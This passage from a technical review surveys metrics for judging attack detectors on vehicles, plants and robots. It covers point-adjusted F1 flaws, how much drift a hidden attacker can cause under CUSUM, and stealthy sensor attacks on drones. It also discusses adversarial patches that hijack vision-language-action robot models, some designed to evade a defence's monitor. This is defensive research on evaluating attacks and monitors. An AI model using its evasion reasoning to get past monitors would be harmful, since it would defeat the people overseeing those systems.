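A plain F1 score treats readings separately and ignores their order. Suppose an attack lasts 10 seconds, or 100 readings. One detector flags the first ten readings and another flags the last ten, and neither raises a false alarm. Both have a precision of 100%, a recall of 10% and an F1 score of 0.18. But the first detector raises its alarm within 0.1 seconds of the start of the attack, while the second takes more than 9 seconds, long after the car in the braking example would have hit the obstacle.

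Point adjustment, a common change to the score, makes the problem worse. If the detector flags at least one reading during an attack, the evaluator counts every reading in that attack as detected. The reasoning is that one alarm is enough to alert an operator. In the earlier example, both detectors would then have a perfect F1 score. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) gives an example with one long attack and two short alarms, only one of which falls within the attack. The same output has an F1 score of 0.17 without point adjustment and 0.95 with it.

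Even random guessing can get a high point-adjusted score. Suppose a recording has 5,000 readings, 500 of them in one long attack, and a detector flags 1% of readings at random.

| Random detector | Without adjustment | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked readings counted as detected | 5 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Normal readings flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Precision | 10% | 92% |
| Recall | 1% | 100% |
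| F1 score | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The detector has a 99.3% chance of flagging at least one reading during the attack, so it will almost always get the high score. At ten readings a second, it raises a false alarm every 10 seconds and takes 10 seconds on average to flag the attack. The same problem occurs with real test data. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which random scores beat the leading methods on most benchmark datasets under point adjustment but came last without it.

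Researchers still use point adjustment. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) reports the point-adjusted "best F1", which is the highest score across all possible thresholds on the test data. An operator has to choose the threshold before any attack happens, so this score is an upper limit that a real system may not reach. The paper acknowledges that point adjustment ignores when the first alarm occurs, and it adds a stricter score.

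### Scores that give credit for early alarms

The stricter score in *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* counts an attack as detected only if the first alarm comes within five readings. An evaluator can set the limit to match a real deadline, such as the 0.18 seconds in the braking example. But an alarm one reading past the limit gets no credit, even if the extra delay hardly affects the vehicle. Five readings also take half a second at ten readings a second but only 0.05 seconds at 100, so two studies with the same limit can apply very different standards.

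Another method, which Sørbø and Ruocco also cover, gives credit only for the part of the attack after the first alarm. If the alarm comes 3 seconds into a 10-second attack, the recall is 70%. But if the same attack lasts 60 seconds, the recall is 95%, although the delay and its consequences for the vehicle are the same. The evaluator can therefore raise the score by letting the attack run longer.

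*Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) proposes gradually reducing the credit for a detection as its delay grows. This avoids a sudden cutoff, but the evaluator has to choose how quickly the credit falls. A curve that suits a slow chemical process would give far too much credit to late detections in a car.

Some corrections fix the problem of random guessing but don't encourage early alarms. One gives a detector credit for the whole attack only if it flags more than a set share of the attack's readings. If that share is 20%, a detector that raises one brief alarm at the start of an attack gets no credit beyond the readings it flagged, while one that flags only the second half gets full credit. In a vehicle, the brief early alarm would be far more useful.

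*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) defines nine properties that a good metric should have and finds that none of 37 existing metrics has all nine. For example, if two detectors differ only in when they first flag an attack, the earlier one should score better, and a detector with fewer false alarms should score higher than an otherwise identical one. Wagner and colleagues also ranked 16 artificial detectors with a selection of metrics, and no two metrics produced the same ranking.

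They also criticise metrics that count alarms shortly before or after an attack as approximately correct. This tolerance can make sense when people have labelled the data by hand and are unsure when a problem began. An attack-injection test logs the exact onset, so an alarm before it is false.

Wagner and colleagues then propose two metrics, LARM and ALARM, and prove that both have all nine properties. These metrics are better than point-adjusted F1 for choosing between detectors on recorded data, but each combines delay, false alarms and repeated alarms into a single score that can't be converted back into seconds or metres. One of the nine properties is also questionable for vehicles. It requires that the timing of a false alarm not affect the score, because no attack is present. But if every alarm triggers the brakes, a false alarm on a busy motorway could cause a collision, while one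 in a car park would only delay the driver.

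## Measuring the damage an undetected attack can do

Detection latency is undefined for an attack that never triggers an alarm. An attacker who knows how the detector works can often stay below its threshold by making each false reading only slightly wrong. For such attacks, the evaluator has to measure how much damage the attacker can do while undetected.

### Why the detection rate fails

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates the problem on a water-treatment testbed, a room-sized plant that purifies real water in six stages. In one stage, a controller starts an acid pump when the water's pH rises above 7.05 and stops it when the pH falls below 6.95. A detector predicts the pH from the state of the pump and computes the residual, which is the difference between the measured and predicted pH.

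Urbina and colleagues applied two tests to the residuals, one that uses only the current residual and CUSUM, which also takes earlier ones into account. They tuned both to a false-alarm probability of 0.01. When the attack reported a falsely high pH, which kept the pump running, both tests raised an alarm. When the attack kept the pump running but reported that it was off, only CUSUM raised an alarm. CUSUM also detected several random attacks, so its detection rate would have been 100%.

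That perfect rate depends on the choice of attacks. An attacker who knows the prediction model, the test and the threshold can choose readings that never trigger an alarm, which makes the detection rate zero by definition. If the defender lowers the threshold, the attacker switches to a smaller attack and the rate stays at zero. The plant is safer because the smaller attack does less damage, but the detection rate doesn't reflect this.

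### What each test lets through

Suppose a detector predicts the water level in a tank from the previous reading and the known inflow. An attacker can make each reading differ slightly from the prediction. Each new prediction starts from the last false reading, so the errors add up, and the reported level can drift from the real one by as much as the sum of these differences, called residuals. The potential damage therefore depends on how large that sum can become without raising an alarm.

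A test that checks each residual separately raises an alarm when |*r*| exceeds a threshold *τ*. An attacker can hold |*r*| at *τ* in every step without triggering the alarm, so the sum of |*r*| after *N* steps is *N* · *τ*.

With CUSUM, the running sum *S*(*k*+1) is never less than *S*(*k*) + |*r*| − *d*. Rearranging this gives a limit on each residual:

|*r*| ≤ *S*(*k*+1) − *S*(*k*) + *d*

When we add up these limits over *N* steps, the intermediate values of *S* cancel, leaving the last value minus the first, plus *N* · *d*. The first value is at least zero and the last can't exceed *T* without an alarm, so the total is at most *T* + *N* · *d*. An attacker can reach this maximum with one residual of *T* + *d* followed by residuals of *d*.

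The table uses the invented values *τ* = 0.8, *T* = 1.0 and *d* = 0.3. It assumes both tests raise false alarms equally often.

| Steps under attack | Each residual alone | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 80 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 301 |

CUSUM allows a larger single jump but much less drift over a long attack. The threshold *T* has little effect over a long attack, since doubling it raises the 100-step total only from 31 to 32. The allowance *d* matters far more, but it must stay above the average normal residual. A defender who wants a smaller *d* therefore needs a model that predicts the plant more accurately.

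### Plotting damage against false alarms

Urbina and colleagues propose plotting the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms. Varying a detector's threshold traces a curve. A detector whose curve lies below another's is better because it limits the attacker more at the same false-alarm interval. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept.

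A point's horizontal position is the time between the detector's false alarms on attack-free data. The evaluator finds its vertical position by designing a new worst-case attack for that detection threshold and measuring how far the attack moves a chosen variable, such as the pH or a car's distance from the centre of its lane.

Urbina and colleagues rate recordings from a working plant as best for counting false alarms, because the noise is real, and simulations as best for testing attacks, because they can't damage real equipment. They rate a physical testbed as partly suitable for both. Combining plant recordings with simulations makes sense only if the detector uses the same model and threshold in each.

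### Results from a testbed, a working plant and a simulated grid

CUSUM limited the attacker more than the test without memory in all three settings. In the testbed's storage tank, the controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. An attacker who makes the reported level rise too slowly causes an overflow once the actual level exceeds the reported level by more than 0.3 m. Urbina and colleagues used 20 undetected attacks that averaged 40 minutes. The test without memory prevented an overflow only at very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented an overflow with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

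That interval is uncertain because the attack-free run lasted only 8 hours and must have contained about three false alarms. If false alarms occur at random, three in 8 hours are consistent with a true average interval from under one hour to about 13 hours.

The tank result is also hard to reconcile with the formula. With one-second steps and the published allowance of 0.002 m, the formula gives a possible drift of 4.8 m in 40 minutes, far more than the tank's 0.3 m margin. Perhaps the attacks did not use the full allowance, or the predictions did not start from the false readings. Anyone who repeats the test should report how the detector makes its predictions.

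For the second setting, Urbina and colleagues recorded more than 200 GB of network traffic at a large water facility in the United States. They calculated how far a hidden attacker could have shifted the recorded signals in 10 minutes, without attacking the facility itself. The third setting was a simulated power grid whose frequency has to stay close to 60 Hz. The test without memory did better than CUSUM only at thresholds so low that a false alarm came every 2.4 seconds. This fits the formula, because a test with *τ* below *d* allows less drift than CUSUM but also flags many normal readings.

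Better physical models also reduced the damage. On the simulated grid, an undetected attack could cause only about a tenth as much deviation when the model used control commands in addition to past measurements. At the water facility, predicting a signal from both its own past and a closely related signal also helped, provided the attacker falsified only one of the two. But that pair had a correlation of 0.9996, so the gain would probably be smaller for most signals.

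In the acidity stage, a pH below 5 would damage the filters and pipes. Urbina and colleagues compared a linear model with two nonlinear models of different complexity, all fitted to data. An attacker could eventually push the pH below 5 against all three, but needed more than 5 minutes against the most complex model and less than 3 minutes against the other two. They also report a 4-minute attack in which the pH stayed above 5 with both nonlinear models, which seems inconsistent with the under-3-minute result for the simpler one unless the thresholds differed.

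The time between false alarms reaches only about two minutes in that comparison and about six for the grid. An operator would probably switch off a detector that raised false alarms this often. The curves don't show whether the models would rank the same at one false alarm a day.

Attackers found it harder to stay hidden when they controlled an actuator, such as a pump or generator, than when they controlled a sensor. An attacker who controls a sensor can report a value that stays below the detection threshold, but one who controls an actuator has to predict how the plant will respond, which on a power grid also depends on consumer demand. The simulation gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the next moment's demand, so the damage it shows is an upper estimate.

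The damage from actuator attacks also depended on the controller. Against a proportional controller, which reacts only to the current error, the attacker could hold the frequency well away from 60 Hz. Adding integral control, which also reacts to accumulated past error, brought the frequency back to 60 Hz, and the attacker had to stop interfering to stay hidden. But the frequency could still deviate sharply before it recovered, and a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators. An evaluator should therefore report both the largest deviation and the final one. Integral control did not reduce the long-term damage from sensor attacks.

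### Hidden attacks on drones and rovers

Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2020) tested hidden attacks on three real vehicles and five simulated ones in *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques*. Two detectors protected the vehicles. One uses control invariants, relationships between commands and motion that should always hold. The other uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a vehicle's state from several sensors. Both add up their prediction errors over a window of 2 to 3.5 seconds, raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold, and then reset the total to zero.

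The table shows average results for the real vehicles. The middle columns show an attack that used small false values to steer the vehicle gradually off course. The last column shows an attack that used larger false values when the drone switched to landing, because both detectors predict poorly at that moment and need a high threshold.

| Vehicle | Planned distance | Off course, control invariants | Off course, Kalman filter | Crashes in the landing attack |
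|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixhawk drone with ArduPilot | 50 m | 11 m | 8 m | 2 of 5 |
| Pixhawk drone with PX4 | 50 m | 12.5 m | 10 m | 2 of 5 |
| Sky Viper drone | 50 m | 15 m | 13 m | 4 of 5 |
| Aion R1 rover | 36 m | 11.2 m | 9 m | Not tested |

In simulations by Dash and colleagues, attacks during take-off and landing crashed the drones in 24 of 30 missions, and a steering attack over 5 km moved a drone 160 m off course. A third attack withheld sensor data for brief periods, lengthening missions by 30% to 68%. None of these attacks triggered an alarm. The researchers altered values inside the autopilot software rather than using sound or radio signals, so the flights show the effect of false data but not how easily an outsider could introduce it.

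The detectors' short memory helps explain the results. Their running total of error returns to zero after each window, so every few seconds the attacker can add more error without raising an alarm. When Dash and colleagues tried their steering attack against SAVIOR, a detector that applies CUSUM over the whole mission, the deviation was about half as large. In another test over 50 m, a simulated rover deviated by 14 m at the usual threshold and by 4 m at a much tighter one.

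Dash and colleagues compare the detectors without giving their false-alarm intervals, which are the other half of the metric. They also warn that SAVIOR may raise more false alarms in external noise such as wind. Some of SAVIOR's advantage might therefore come from stricter tuning. An evaluator would need to measure false alarms on attack-free flights in varied weather to place the three detectors on one plot.

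### What carries over to learned detectors

The most complex pH model limited the attacker more than the simpler models did, and it is the closest thing to a learned detector in these studies. Learned models may therefore do well on this metric, but their worst case is harder to calculate.

An evaluator can apply CUSUM to the anomaly score of any learned detector, and the limit *T* + *N* · *d* then holds for the total score. But a limit on the score doesn't limit the damage, because the score isn't in metres and a neural network might give a low score to a large error in a situation that was rare in its training data.

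The evaluator therefore has to search for the worst attack by repeatedly changing the false readings, keeping changes that increase the deviation and rejecting those that trigger an alarm. This search gives a lower limit on the maximum damage, because a better search might find a worse attack, whereas the formula gives an upper limit. A detector can also look safe because the search method works poorly against it. The curves of two learned detectors are comparable only if the evaluator spends the same search effort on each, preferably using more than one search method.

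If each closed-loop run takes a minute and each threshold needs 1,000 runs, the search for a ten-point curve takes about a week on one computer. Choosing the most damaging false reading at each step, as Urbina and colleagues did, saves time but can miss attacks that start gently and do more harm later, for example by gradually shifting the recent history from which a learned model makes its predictions.

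Some defences combine a learned model with a fixed rule, so part of the worst case can be calculated. For example, the correction by Tsai and colleagues blends in a learned repair as the gap between the camera's and the LiDAR's distances grows from a lower to an upper threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0.3 m and 1.0 m, the weight on the repair grows evenly between them, and the LiDAR reading and the repair are both perfect. A false shift of 0.3 m is not corrected at all. A shift of 0.5 m gives the repair a weight of 0.29, which leaves an error of about 0.36 m in the distance used for braking, the largest that any shift can cause. An evaluator who tested only the lower threshold would miss this. The real repair also relies on recent readings, which the attacker may have altered, so the evaluator would still have to search for the additional error.

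### When the damage has a limit

The total *T* + *N* · *d* keeps growing as long as the attack lasts, but in some plants the damage levels off because part of the error disappears at each step. Suppose a hidden attacker can add 0.5 m of error at each step and 90% of the existing error carries over to the next. The error then approaches 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 m and never exceeds it. If 99% carries over, the limit is 50 m. If all of it carries over, as with a drone's position, there is no limit, because a drone that has drifted sideways doesn't return unless something corrects it.

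*On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) extends this calculation to linear systems with several variables and random noise. It calculates an ellipsoid that, with a chosen probability, contains the estimation errors a hidden attacker can cause. The estimation error is the gap between the plant's true state and the controller's estimate of it. If the plant is unstable without its controller, the error has no finite limit.

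Murguia and Ruths define hiding more strictly, as keeping the alarm rate exactly normal, because an attacker who causes no alarms may be noticed when the usual false alarms stop. But if 1% of normal readings trigger an alarm, the attacker can make 1% of the false readings as extreme as they like without changing the alarm rate. Murguia and Ruths show that the possible damage then has no limit unless the defender also monitors the average and spread of the residuals.

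The defender can also shrink the ellipse by making the controller's estimate rely less on the sensors. If the estimate ignores the sensors, false readings have no effect, but the controller can no longer correct its own errors. Murguia and Ruths therefore look for the setting that gives the smallest ellipse while still handling normal noise well enough. An evaluator comparing two detectors should keep this setting the same for both, or a change in the estimator could be mistaken for an improvement in the detector.

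### Changing the threshold at random

A defender can also make the threshold harder to exploit by changing it. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021), the defender periodically picks a threshold at random from a fixed set. The attacker knows the thresholds in the set and the probability of each, but not which one is in use.

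Suppose a low threshold gives one false alarm an hour and lets a hidden attacker cause a 10 m deviation, while a high threshold gives one every 10 hours and allows 40 m. The method of Umsonst and colleagues would use the high threshold 10/40, or 25%, of the time, as long as false alarms are not too burdensome. An attacker who aims for 40 m then succeeds a quarter of the time and averages 10 m, the same as with the safe 10 m attack. Compared with always using the low threshold, the defender reduces false alarms from 1 to 0.775 an hour without increasing the attacker's average gain.

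The calculation assumes that the attack ends before the threshold next changes and that a detected attack does no harm. The second assumption is doubtful for vehicles, because a car can crash between the alarm and the response. The worst case is still 40 m, so an evaluator should report both the average and the largest deviation for this kind of defence.

### How much the attacker should know

Some of the knowledge that the all-knowing attacker is assumed to have is easy to acquire. Dash and colleagues needed data from only 5 to 7 missions to build a usable copy of a detector's prediction model, without the vehicle's detailed specifications. Their attacker needed access to the vehicle's control data, so the result doesn't show that a bystander could do the same.

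Other assumptions are harder to defend, such as that the attacker knows future electricity demand or, as Murguia and Ruths assume, controls every sensor at once. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can move the plant to any state while making the residuals look normal. Against such an attacker, all residual-based detectors fail equally, so the test can't rank them.

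Milošević, Sandberg and Johansson (2018), in *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems*, argue that simpler attacks are more likely and that comparing weaknesses under a single type of attack can bias a risk assessment. For example, a weakness may let an attacker block a signal but not change it. Their method measures the probability that a critical variable, such as a temperature, leaves its safe range under each of several types of attack, including blocked signals, replayed recordings and false data. It judges how well an attack is hidden by how closely the residuals under attack resemble normal ones, so the result doesn't depend on a particular detector.

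The all-knowing attacker is a sensible standard for comparing detectors because the ranking doesn't depend on which attacks the evaluator thought of. An operator deciding which weakness to fix first also needs results for attackers who have only the capabilities each weakness would give them.

The standard is too lenient in one respect, because it assumes the attacker wants to stay hidden until the end. Milošević and colleagues point out that an attacker can prepare undetected and then attack openly. In the earlier braking example, a car at 30 mph with a hidden obstacle 20 m ahead had to detect the attack within 0.18 seconds. If an undetected attack had first brought the car 2 m closer to the obstacle than its software estimated, only about 0.03 seconds would remain.

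## Measuring safety impact and mission success

An undetected attack that pushes a drone 10 m off course may be harmless over an empty field but cause a crash next to a building. Evaluators therefore also have to record what the machine hit or nearly hit, and whether it completed its mission.

### Measures of physical harm

Five measures cover most vehicle tests. The examples are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
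|---|---|---|
| Collision or violation rate | Runs with at least one collision (or broken rule) ÷ all runs | 3 of 60 runs: 5% |
| Distance past the line | max(0, *x*_stop − *x*_line), with both positions measured along the road | Bumper at 52 m, line at 50 m: 2 m |
| Impact speed | √(*v*² − 2*as*), after braking at *a* over a distance *s* from speed *v* | 10 m/s, braking at 6 m/s² over 6 m: 5.3 m/s |
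| Smallest time to collision | Lowest value of gap ÷ closing speed while the gap is shrinking | 20 m behind a car and 5 m/s faster: 4 s |
| Deviation from the path | Distance from the nearest point on the planned path, measured at right angles to it | 0.4 m left of the lane centre |

A collision rate gives a scrape and a fatal crash the same weight. In the earlier braking example, a detection latency of 0.5 seconds led to a collision at 7.2 m/s, and a latency of 0.9 seconds led to one at 10.8 m/s. The faster impact has 2.25 times as much energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. A collision rate per run also depends on run length. If a car has a 1% chance of a collision in each kilometre, it will collide in about 2% of 2 km runs and 18% of 20 km runs.

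Time to collision is useful when collisions are rare, because it shows how close the other runs came to one. But it is undefined when a car follows another at the same speed, even if the gap is only 5 m at 30 m/s, so evaluators should also record the smallest gap.

The maximum deviation from the path matters as much as the average, because a brief but dangerous deviation barely changes the average. If a car stays 0.1 m from the lane centre for 10 minutes, except for 2 seconds when it is 3 m away and in the oncoming lane, its average deviation is 0.11 m.

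All five measures must use the machine's true position. If an attack shifts a drone's position reading by 3 m, the drone flies 3 m off course while its own log shows it on course. On a real vehicle, the evaluator needs an instrument that the attack can't affect, such as cameras that track the vehicle from outside.

### When success and safety disagree

A mission criterion has to state the goal, the tolerance, the time limit and the events that count as failure even if the robot reaches the goal. If it leaves out those events, a robot can do harm and still be scored as successful. In LIBERO, for example, success depends only on where the objects end up, so an arm that hits something while moving the bowl to the plate can still succeed, and an arm that stops safely before finishing fails.

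*SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) describes a simulated drone that was flying at 30 m, with orders to stay above 25 m, when an attack on its gyroscope sent it into a dive. An existing recovery method prevented a crash but flew the drone at 15 m, where it could have hit obstacles that the altitude limit was meant to avoid. A metric that counted only crashes would have recorded this as a successful recovery.

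Evaluators can avoid the problem by counting four outcomes separately. The table compares two invented defences over 100 attacked runs each.

| Outcome | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Finished without harm | 70 | 65 |
| Finished after a collision | 10 | 0 |
| Stopped safely without finishing | 5 | 33 |
| Did not finish because of a collision | 15 | 2 |
| Mission success, if only finishing counts | 80% | 65% |
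| Collision rate | 25% | 2% |

Defence A looks better on mission success but far worse on safety. Most road vehicle operators would choose Defence B. The choice is harder for a drone, because stopping means landing wherever it is.

### Four runs of the same scenario

To measure what a defence does, an evaluator needs four kinds of run: clean (no attack and no defence), attacked, attacked with the defence, and clean with the defence. Each scenario should keep the same starting position, route, weather and attack onset in all four, so that the difference between runs comes from the attack or the defence. If *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are the success rates in that order, then

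harm from the attack = *A* − *B*

benefit of the defence = *C* − *B*

cost of the defence = *A* − *D*

Many studies leave out runs with the defence on and no attack, although most machines spend nearly all their time without an attacker. Suppose a defence raises the success rate by 40 percentage points under attack and lowers it by 8 points otherwise. It improves the overall success rate only if more than 8/(8 + 40), or one in six, of all missions come under attack. A defence that lowers the overall success rate may still be worthwhile if it turns collisions into safe stops, but then the safety measures have to justify it.

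*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) measured how much a guard lowers the success rate of a VLA model that writes a plan in words before moving the robot. The guard combines two monitors, one that compares the plan with the instruction and one that looks for movements unlike those in normal runs. If the combined score is too high, the guard stops the robot, and the run counts as a failure. On clean runs, the guard lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. When an attacker altered the camera images, the success rate was 49.8% without the guard and 42.2% with it.

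The guard could never have raised the success rate, because it can only stop a robot and every stop counts as a failure. The same results look better for safety. The guard stopped 27.7% of the attacked runs. Runs that would have succeeded made up about 8 percentage points of that, and runs that would have failed made up about 20. The guard stopped about two in five of the runs that were going to fail. Trinh and colleagues applied it to recorded runs and did not measure collisions, so it is unknown whether those stops would have prevented any harm.

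Trinh and colleagues' study also shows how a comparison can mislead when two defences raise false alarms at different rates. At one setting, the combined guard seemed to be 24.6 points better than a version that reads only the plan, but the plan-only version was stopping 40% to 67% of clean runs. When they set both to stop about 8% of clean runs, the plan-only version had the higher success rate under attack, 48.8% against 42.2%. Even this comparison is not quite fair, because the plan-only version actually stopped 3.7% of clean runs and the combined guard 8.5%.

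### A vehicle that has to stay quiet

Wu and Rodriguez (2026), in *A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark*, built a simulation around a mission instead of a detector. The mission is silent watch, in which a military vehicle switches off its engine and runs its sensors and radios from a battery. The simulated watch lasts 45 minutes. The battery starts 80% full, and the mission ends early if the charge falls to 20% or the voltage drops too low. A controller reduces comfort loads, such as climate control, when the battery runs low.

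The attack adds 50 percentage points to the charge reading, capped at 100%, so the controller keeps the comfort loads running too long. The defence predicts the charge from the power the battery has supplied. If the reading differs from the prediction by more than 8 points for 5 seconds, the defence raises an alarm and cuts the comfort loads for the rest of the mission.

The benchmark has five metrics: endurance, the share of critical demand served, a cost for unserved demand, the time at unsafe voltage and the time to detection. The cost is

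*J* = (10 × unserved critical energy + unserved comfort energy) / (10 × critical energy requested + comfort energy requested)

| | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endurance | 45.00 min | 42.90 min | 45.00 min |
| Critical demand served | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cost *J* | 0.021 | 0.053 | 0.045 |
| Time at unsafe voltage | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Time to detection | – | No alarm | 5 s |

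The cost is nearly the same for the attacked run, which failed, and the defended run, which completed the watch. It is above zero even in the clean run because the controller normally cuts some comfort loads. Endurance distinguishes the two runs, but it is capped at 45 minutes, so it doesn't show whether the defended vehicle had an hour of charge left or a few seconds.

Wu and Rodriguez also varied how much of the comfort load the defence cuts after an alarm.

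| Share of comfort load cut | Endurance | Cost *J* |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44.54 min | 0.022 |
| 40% | 45.00 min | 0.023 |
| 80% | 45.00 min | 0.045 |
| 100% | 45.00 min | 0.056 |

At 20%, the vehicle failed 28 seconds before the end, although the defence had detected the attack early. This setting has the lowest cost in the table, so ranking the settings by cost alone would select the only one that fails. With everything cut, the vehicle completes the mission, but the cost is higher than that of the undefended attack. Wu and Rodriguez chose 80% for the main test to leave a margin for errors in the model.

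The benchmark does not test the defence without an attack. In the simulation, such a run would probably look like the clean one, since the 8-point threshold is more than five times the typical noise in the charge reading. But a real battery loses capacity with age. If it held 20% less energy than the defence assumed, its charge would fall faster than predicted, and the gap would reach 8 points after the battery had supplied about 7.7 kWh. The defence would then cut the comfort loads without an attack.

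### Recovery on drones and rovers

SpecGuard is a learned controller that takes over a drone or rover when a separate detector raises an alarm. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman trained it to follow 12 rules, such as staying 5 m from obstacles and within a fenced area. They counted a recovery as successful if the vehicle reached its final waypoint to within 5 m without crashing or stalling. They also measured two other things:

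violation rate = rule violations that occurred / violations the attacks were meant to cause

mission delay = (time under attack − time without attack) / typical time without attack

Average delay leaves out missions that never finish, so it should appear next to the share of missions that finished.

The table compares SpecGuard in simulation with DeLorean, an earlier method from the same research group. Both the overt and the stealthy attacks falsified one sensor at a time, but only the overt ones made large, obvious changes.

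| | SpecGuard | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|
| Successful recovery, overt attacks | 92.1% | About 46% |
| Violation rate, overt attacks | 13.5% | About 66% |
| Failed recoveries that ended in a collision, overt attacks | 0% | 81% |
| Successful recovery, stealthy attacks | 90.4% | 43% |
| Violation rate, stealthy attacks | 14.8% | 69.5% |

The third row matters most for safety. DeLorean failed in about 54% of missions, and 81% of those failures were collisions, so about 44% of its missions ended in a collision. In SpecGuard's failed missions, the vehicle missed the 5 m target without hitting anything. Mission success also does not guarantee safety. SpecGuard failed in 7.9% of missions but had a violation rate of 13.5%, so if each violation belongs to a different mission, at least 5.6% of missions counted as successful despite a broken rule.

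DeLorean's own results are very different. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024) report in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* that it recovered vehicles in 93% of cases, even when the attack falsified several sensors at once. DeLorean identifies the sensors under attack, replaces their readings with estimates based on earlier trustworthy data and keeps using the other sensors.

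Several differences between the two studies could explain the drop from 93% to 46%. The DeLorean study accepted a landing within 10 m of the destination instead of 5 m, and it assumed no obstacles in the vehicle's path. The SpecGuard tests took place in simulated cities, parks and suburbs, where a drone that wanders off course can hit something. Neither figure is wrong, but the 93% recovery rate is misleading unless it is reported as applying to open space.

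The choice of tolerance alone can determine whether a mission counts as a success. In one flight from the DeLorean study, an older recovery method ignored all the drone's sensors during an attack. The drone climbed to 18 m instead of 10 m, and after a second attack it landed 15 m from its destination without crashing. The mission failed with a 10 m tolerance but would have succeeded with a 20 m one.

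Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman included a version of the fourth kind of run. In 500 simulated flights without an attack, they triggered false alarms on purpose so that SpecGuard took control, and SpecGuard broke none of the rules. An earlier training method, which rewarded the controller only for keeping or breaking each rule and ignored how close it came to breaking one, led to violations in about 25% of cases. These flights show that an unnecessary takeover was safe in simulation, but they don't measure how often the detector would cause one.

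They then flew 20 missions with a real drone and drove 20 with a real rover, adding false values to the sensor data in software.

| | Recovery success | Violation rate | Mission delay | Extra processor load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 90% | 10% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Rover | 100% | 5% | 5.9% | 13.7% |

Neither vehicle crashed. In a separate simulated test that attacked the GPS and gyroscope at once, SpecGuard's violation rate was 24%, whereas the main results assume an attacker who can reach only one sensor.

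### A defended robot arm

Wang, Xu and Li's defence compares a robot arm's joint sensors with its camera image. They ran all four kinds of test in LIBERO, with 100 attempts per group of tasks, and the table gives some of their success rates. VLA-Hijack, UPA-RFAS and UPA are printed patches. Wang, Xu and Li used UPA on the real arm.

| Model, tasks and attack | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with defence | Clean, with defence |
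|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial, VLA-Hijack | 78% | 0% | 64% | 79% |
| OpenVLA, Long, VLA-Hijack | 53% | 7% | 42% | 55% |
| π0, Spatial, VLA-Hijack | 95% | 12% | 84% | 94% |
| π0, Object, UPA-RFAS | 95% | 97% | 98% | 94% |
| OpenVLA, real arm, UPA | 95% | 25% | 80% | Not reported |

In the first row, the defence raised success under attack from 0% to 64%, which is 82% of the clean rate, and did not lower success when there was no attack. Such percentages are meaningful only if the attack does harm. In the fourth row the patch did none, so the share of the harm that the defence repaired, (98 − 97)/(95 − 97), is a meaningless −50%.

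The defence's small effect on normal operation depends on how it responds to an alarm. On the Spatial tasks with OpenVLA, it raised false alarms on 2.8% of clean images. If it had stopped the arm each time, and the alarms were independent, about 94% of tasks lasting 100 images would have ended early. Instead, it hides the suspicious part of the image and lets the arm continue, which seems to do little harm when the alarm is false.

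On the real arm, the defence detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials. The arm completed its task in 16 of them, compared with 5 of 20 without the defence. The missing fourth run is a more serious gap here than in simulation, where the camera position and joint angles are exact.

Wang, Xu and Li also tested an attacker who knew the defence and designed patches to avoid detection. In simulation, patches that avoided detection were about as harmless as a patch of random noise. They acknowledge that the defence can't detect an attack that makes the model misjudge an object but leaves its view of the arm intact. Because they report only task success, their results don't distinguish a failed attempt in which the arm missed the bowl from one in which it struck the table.

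### One score for a whole route

CARLA's driving score combines mission and safety in one number, *R* × *P*, where *R* is the percentage of the route completed. In version 1.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving models, the penalty *P* is:

*P* = 0.5^(pedestrians hit) × 0.6^(vehicles hit) × 0.65^(fixed objects hit) × 0.7^(red lights run) × 0.8^(stop signs run)

Sahu and colleagues used this version for their attacks on driving models. The CARLA project has since released newer versions with different rules, so a score is hard to interpret without the version number.

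Suppose a car completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light. The penalty multiplier *P* is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the score is 80 × 0.42 = 33.6.

| Run | *R* | *P* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops safely halfway after an alarm | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Hits a pedestrian and drives on to the end | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Runs three stop signs and finishes | 100 | 0.512 | 51.2 |
| Hits a car and gets stuck after 80% of the route | 80 | 0.6 | 48 |

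The score doesn't distinguish between a defence that stops the car safely and one that lets it hit a pedestrian. It also ignores impact speed, so a bump in a car park lowers the score as much as a crash at 50 km/h. It penalises each infraction regardless of how far the car drives, so a longer route gives an attack more chances to lower the score. An attack that stops a car early can therefore appear less severe than one that lets it keep driving badly.

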